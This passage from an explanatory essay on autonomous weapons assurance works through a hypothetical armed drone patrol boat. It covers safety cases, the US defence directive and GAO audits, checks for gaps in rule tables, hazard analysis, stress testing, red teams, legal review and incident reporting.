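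SACE, a companion method from 2022, covers the whole machine. In one stage, developers must show that the machine can detect when it is leaving the conditions its designers planned for, and show what it will do then. This is close to requiring a fallback rule, though searching for unplanned conditions is a separate task.

British defence has long experience of safety cases, and an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft had one when it caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006. All 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the safety case had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had treated the case as paperwork. An assurance case for an autonomous weapon could be treated the same way, particularly if the manufacturer writes it and nobody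 is paid to look for flaws in the argument.

Britain still requires safety cases for military equipment, under Def Stan 00-056. Since November 2024 the Ministry of Defence has also had a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, which covers AI from planning and data through verification to use. It applies the 2022 policy's requirement for human involvement but does not prescribe what a weapon should do under attack. NATO leaves most of the checking to its members. Its 2021 AI strategy says members should test each application within "explicit, well-defined use cases", nearly the wording of the American principle on reliability. For the patrol boat, much depends on who defines the use. If it is defined as escort under supervision, the tests may never cover an hour of jamming.

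### What the American directive asks for

The Department of Defense's testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the department buys it. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and try to break into the system's software. After the system is fielded, someone must monitor it for changes that call for more tests.

The directive does not set an acceptable failure rate. It requires testing to give "sufficient confidence", at a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended engagement. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so the department evidently recognised the need for numbers. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether the patrol boat would need to complete 300 trials without a failure or 300,000.

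Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram an AI weapon with new data, which any navy facing new jammers would want. This conflicts with the requirement to test any later change to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. A change in how the system moves between states may require retesting the whole weapon. Adding an arrow to the boat's diagram, so that the boat can request permission to fire as soon as a craft shoots, would be such a change. A strict tester would discard much of the old test record each time. This is another reason to keep the gun lock separate, since its test evidence stays valid when the rest of the software changes, provided engineers can show that the changes don't affect it.

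### Ten projects under audit

How carefully the Pentagon checks its AI in practice is mostly hidden, but in October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an unusual look inside. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors questioned officials about ten of them, which included software that recognises targets. The answers appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*:

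- Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six "responsible AI" tenets, which include verification and real-time monitoring.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once it was in use.

The first figure may be a good sign, because a team that has found no risks has probably not looked for them. The third is the most worrying for a weapon, because the directive expects continued monitoring and an enemy's new tactic will show up first in the records of weapons already at sea. But the auditors selected the ten, some were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so the result doesn't show that 30 per cent of military AI lacks monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who led the audit, also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and are not binding.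 Most of the teams had taken at least first steps to follow them.

The Pentagon division meant to help such teams had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October. Defense Secretary Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

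### Who checks the tests

The armed services test their own weapons, and a service that wants a boat quickly has reason to be lenient. Congress therefore created an independent office in 1983, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to approve test plans for major weapons and judge the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he cited a review that found redundant and non-essential functions, and that the department estimated the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

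The Pentagon's weapons testing office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and later back up to 45. Its naval section fell from 15 posts to six and had eight in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes the office oversees dropped from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled. But remaining staff told GAO that they were covering subjects they did not know well. One of the gaps was electronic warfare, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). An evaluator would need that expertise to judge how a boat behaves under jamming. GAO warned of a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a case of this happening.

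The navy would most likely buy an armed drone boat through a fast-track purchase. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, and its staff feared that the services might use the fast track to avoid legally required testing. The directive's testing rules would still apply to the boat, but the navy might be the only body checking its own compliance.

The proposed two-thirds cut would take the office's budget from $336.1 million in 2026 to $112.4 million in 2027, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026). The Senate committee's bill would rely on the same office to check autonomous weapons. Congress had not settled the defence budget by 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The last defence act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.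 In an August letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published, members of the two armed services committees argued that the department was not meeting that requirement. They also complained that all of the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Those reports were among the few places where outsiders could read how a weapon had performed in its tests.

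## Finding the cases a rule misses

Most tests of the patrol boat check whether it follows its rules. The boat can follow all of them and still do something its navy never wanted, because rules have gaps. A gap is a situation in which the rules give no instruction, conflicting instructions, or an instruction that is plainly unwanted. Drafters can find many gaps on paper, before anyone writes software.

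### Counting the gaps in four rules

Under its first rule set, the boat had to ask its operator before firing if the link was up (Rule 1), go home without firing if the link was down (Rule 2), fire at once if a crewed ship was in danger (Rule 3) and hold fire if civilians were near (Rule 4).

No rule depends on the type of attacker or on whether the boat has identified it. Those two conditions combine in six ways, so each combination of link, civilians and ship covers six of the 108 situations.

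| | Ship safe | Ship in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Link up | Ask first (18) | Ask first, but fire at once: clash (18) |
| Link down | Go home without firing (18) | Go home without firing, but fire at once: clash (18) |
| Link degraded, civilians near | Do not fire (6) | Fire at once, but do not fire: clash (6) |
| Link degraded, civilians absent or unknown | No rule (12) | Fire at once (12) |

Rule 4 also applies to some situations in the top two rows, but it causes no new clash where the ship is safe, because the boat can hold fire while it asks or goes home. The rules therefore give no instruction in 12 situations and clashing orders in 42, so half of the 108 situations have a gap. Nobody has yet checked whether the instructions in the other half are sensible.

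A program can do the same count on a much larger table. If C₁ to Cₙ are the conditions that trigger the rules, it checks two things:

- **Completeness:** C₁ ∨ C₂ ∨ … ∨ Cₙ is true in every situation.
- **Consistency:** Cᵢ ∧ Cⱼ is never true if rules *i* and *j* give incompatible orders.

People still have to tell the program which orders are incompatible.

*Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements* (1996), by Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson, is the model for this kind of check. They analysed the specification of TCAS II, the system aboard airliners that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The specification had too many states for a program to visit them all, so their software took one part of the state diagram at a time and compared the conditions on the transitions out of it. The specification was incomplete if no transition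 applied in some case, and inconsistent if two applied at once. The software found real omissions and contradictions in a specification that people had already reviewed.

Such tools also raise false alarms, because they may treat related statements about numbers as unrelated. In the patrol boat's rules, one might flag the case of a craft that is both nearer than 500 metres and farther than 1,000. But the method works on large systems. Engineers began writing requirements as tables for the US Navy's A-7 attack aircraft in the 1970s, and Lockheed later used a related method for flight software with more than 230,000 lines of code.

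### What a default repairs

The simplest repair for the 12 situations that no rule covers is a fifth rule telling the boat to hold fire and keep station when no other rule applies. The program then reports that the table is complete. It would report the same if the fifth rule told the boat to open fire, because it checks only that the boat has an instruction in every situation.

Ranking the rules removes the 42 clashes, but the check again passes rankings that produce very different behaviour. Suppose Rule 4, on civilians, always comes first. If Rule 3 comes next, the boat fires without asking in 36 situations, including 12 in which an operator is available to answer. If Rules 1 and 2 come before Rule 3, it fires without asking in only 12 situations, all with the link degraded.

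Under the more cautious ranking, when an enemy starts jamming, the link counts as degraded for 13 seconds, and the boat will fire at whatever it takes to be attacking the ship. Once the link counts as down, the boat goes home and stops defending the ship. In nine of the 12 situations, the boat has not identified the attacker or does not know whether civilians are near. No commander would choose this behavior, but the program cannot detect the problem because every situation now has exactly one instruction.

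A person reading the finished table might notice it, and might also notice that no rule uses the attacker's type, although the case for automatic defence depends largely on the difference between a missile and a boat with people in it. When drafters list a condition that no rule uses, it is a good sign that they forgot something.

The check does not cover conditions that nobody listed, such as a ceasefire or a craft that is returning home. Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of situations in the table. Ten more would produce 110,592 situations, which a program could count quickly but which would be too many for any group of lawyers to read.

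### The same check on the American directive

Real policy has gaps too. The Department of Defense's directive exempts some defensive weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them. Its glossary defines supervision as the operator's ability to step in and end an engagement, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", before unacceptable damage occurs. The directive counts jamming as a cause of failure, so the operator must be able to intervene even when an enemy is jamming the link.

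A sailor can do that with a gun aboard her own ship because she can reach the switch, but an operator who controls a boat only by radio cannot if the link fails. Read strictly, the exemption never covered a boat that goes on choosing targets after losing its link, because such a boat was never operator-supervised. Read leniently, the exemption requires only that designers provided an override, or that the boat's limits are tight enough to prevent unacceptable damage before contact returns.

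The strict reading fits the directive's wording better. It also keeps the exemption useful, since a boat that stops automatic fire when its link fails would still qualify. But the directive doesn't state that condition, so a program office in a hurry could adopt the lenient reading in good faith.

What the directive requires once supervision has gone depends on the moment:

| When the link fails | What the published text requires |
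|---|---|
| The commander expected jamming and left automatic fire on | Specific approval beforehand, because she is using the weapon outside the exemption |
| An engagement is under way | The boat finishes within its limits or terminates |
| The boat comes under attack, with no engagement under way | No specific instruction; the law of war and the rules of engagement apply |

The last row describes the patrol boat's case. The directive limits an engagement by "operational constraints" as well as time and area, so a commander can partly close the gap by making supervision one of those constraints. The boat would then have to end any engagement when it lost contact, and its designers could also prevent it from starting one without contact.

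Two Senate bills from June 2026 would change the wording without closing the gap. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require the same manual-control fail-safes as the Senate committee's framework, specifically for when an enemy is jamming a weapon and a remote operator cannot use them. The bill avoids this contradiction by adding "when appropriate given system design", which works like a default rule that covers every case but leaves the answer to the designer. The same phrase softens a clash in the bill's certification rule, which requires that a weapon able to fight without supervision allow people to supervise it.

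Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would partly settle a different question, whether a crewed craft counts as equipment. It defines a "materiel target" to include a military vessel but not an individual. A navy's patrol craft would qualify even with its crew aboard, although sinking it would kill them. The definition would leave open whether a borrowed fishing boat carrying armed men also qualifies.

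### Asking how each command could go wrong

Hazard analysis starts from the harm people want to prevent. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), grew out of Leveson's later work at MIT. Analysts list the losses they fear, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask four questions about every command. For the command that locks the patrol boat's gun, the answers might be:

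| Question | Example |
|---|---|
| Could it be unsafe if nobody gives the command? | The operator sees a ferry, but jamming blocks her order to lock |
| Could it be unsafe to give it? | The gun locks while a missile is heading for the ship |
| Could it come too early or too late? | The gun locks after 15 seconds of silence, but the boat fires at the ferry in the fourteenth |
| Could it end too soon or last too long? | The link returns, but the gun stays locked |

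The analysts then work out what could cause each case and write a requirement to prevent it. By doing this for the third example, they would have found the 13-second window that the completeness check accepted.

Leveson, who invented the method, reports in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that two people spent five months applying it to the American ballistic missile defence system. They found so many ways the system could launch an interceptor by accident that the agency in charge delayed deployment and testing for six months to fix them. Although this is Leveson's own account, the delay is fairly strong evidence that the agency took the findings seriously.

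The method depends on the diagram, so if the analysts leave out a neutral coastguard cutter, the four questions will not reveal it. STPA also doesn't estimate how often each unsafe case will occur, so a navy with a list of 300 still has to decide which ones matter.

### Letting a program search for failures

Random simulation is unlikely to find a rare failure. Suppose the boat shoots at a ferry only when five things go wrong in the same run, each with a chance of 1 in 20. If they are independent, this happens on average once in 3.2 million runs. A search program can instead steer the runs toward failure. It chooses the waves, the sensor errors and the movements of other craft, keeps whatever brought the boat closer to a wrong shot, and varies the rest. If it can find the five faults one at a time, it needs only about 100 runs.

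Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues used such a search on a prototype of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). Their program controlled the random parts of simulated encounters, such as how pilots responded to an alert. Among all the sequences of events x₁ to x_T that ended in failure, it looked for the one with the largest probability,

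p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T).

It found encounters that ended in near mid-air collisions and gave the designers specific cases to study. The preference for likely events makes sense for accidents, but weapon testers would have to drop that preference for anything an enemy controls.

A search can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce. If nobody has modelled glare from a low sun, the search will not reveal that the camera misses craft coming out of it. The search also finds only what testers have defined as failure. If they count only wrong shots, it will miss runs in which the boat goes home and the supply ship sinks.

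### Hiring people to play the enemy

People can exploit weaknesses that nobody modelled. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA project in which engineers trained a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around in front of it for several days. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected from about 300 metres away, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and a navy's camera for spotting boats could have a similar weakness.

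How much an opposing team finds depends on how much freedom it has. In the American exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the opposing side in a setting much like the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception, then attacked with missiles and swarms of small boats, sinking 16 American ships in the simulation. Thousands of troops were waiting to train, so the controllers refloated the ships and restricted his options for the rest of the exercise. The restrictions also ruled out the kind of move that had exposed the weakness.

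Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would require an independent team to attack any weapon that can fight unsupervised, under jamming, spoofing and broken communications, before the Pentagon fields it. It would also require new tests after a significant software update or a change in the weapon's surroundings.

Such teams tend to miss accidents involving friendly forces. A team that wins by sinking the supply ship has little reason to simulate a light aircraft straying towards the patrol boat. Full-strength jamming is also hard to practise near ports and airports because it disrupts civilian navigation. Crisis wargames instead mostly test what leaders decide after a weapon has fired.

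### What lawyers catch

The Department of Defense's directive requires a legal review, covering domestic and international law, of every purchase or modification of an autonomous weapon. A weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before fielding. A lawyer is likely to ask about neutral waters, people who surrender and craft that turn away, and engineers may have left these cases out of their list of conditions.

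A legal reviewer has to decide whether a weapon is lawful, which is a narrower question than whether its rules are wise. In 1988 an American military legal review concluded that forces could lawfully use lasers against enemy soldiers, even though the lasers might blind them. In 1995 governments agreed on a treaty protocol banning lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the Pentagon gave up such weapons.

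A lawyer would probably accept the patrol boat's Rule 2 as well, because an escort that goes home without firing does not attack anyone. The lawyer also relies on the engineers' description of the boat. If they lengthen its 15-second timer in a routine software update and do not consider this a modification, the lawyer may never learn of the change.

### Learning from near misses

Some gaps will survive all these checks and appear only in use. Aviation offers a good example of how to find them before they cause deaths. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew and the controllers had understood the approach clearance differently. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system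 existed for warning TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting system for American aviation, which has since received well over a million reports.

Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would have the Pentagon follow that model as far as practicable. Units would have to report malfunctions that affect the use of force, anomalous behaviour, and human-machine interaction failures that weaken control. They would also have to report any case in which a weapon selected a target against its commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if it never fired. Operators could raise doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal.

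Those near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. Suppose a gap in its rules makes the patrol boat select a ferry as a target on one patrol in 1,000, and another safeguard stops the shot nine times out of ten. Over 2,000 patrols across a fleet, the chance of at least one such selection is about 86 per cent, while the chance of at least one shooting is about 18 per cent. If crews report what they see, the first warning has a 90 per cent chance of coming before anyone is hurt.

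Congress may create something of this kind. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill includes "a centralized incident reporting repository", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*, and Liang reports that the committee drew substantially on Kelly's text. The House version has its own programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which also covers development and testing, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Because both bills include a version of the idea, it has a fair chance of surviving a compromise.

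A repository will miss incidents that nobody sees. A boat that sinks while out of contact leaves no record, and if a boat selects a wrong target but comes home safely, people may not notice unless someone reads its logs. Kelly's list of reportable events is also poorly suited to cases where a boat holds back. If the boat follows Rule 2 exactly, goes home and leaves the ship to its attackers, it has neither malfunctioned nor selected a wrong target. The defense secretary could add a category for such cases.

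Reporting a fault does not ensure that anyone fixes it. The Defense Science Board found that the electronic query Patriot used to recognise friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that the problem had never been robustly fixed.

### Rules that outsiders cannot check

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive omits the clause on lost links that was in the 2012 version. People outside the services can see that change because both versions are public, but they can't check for similar changes in the classified orders and settings that a commander loads into a boat.

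The bills would add only a few readers. Under Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the Pentagon would publish its testing standards but would give the defence committees a classified briefing on trends in the incident repository twice a year. Gillibrand's Senate bill would have the Pentagon describe a weapon's fallback procedures to the two armed services committees at least 15 days before first deploying that category of weapon, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Members of Congress could then ask about a gap like the one in the boat's rules, if the description was detailed enough to reveal it.

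Secrecy is reasonable because an enemy who read the patrol boat's table would learn about the boat's 13 seconds of unsupervised fire and could arrange for a neutral ferry to be in the way. But he could learn nearly as much by probing the boat on several nights, so classification only delays him. It also shuts out academics and foreign lawyers almost completely.

A navy could reduce the drawbacks of secrecy without publishing its rules. It could have cleared auditors from outside the chain of command run the completeness check, then release the number of situations they examined and the number of gaps they found and repaired. Those figures would show that the check had been done, but they would not let outsiders judge whether the default was wise. President Johnson's advisers could spot the flaw in his advance nuclear orders in 1968 because they could read the text, which historians could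 not do until it was declassified decades later.
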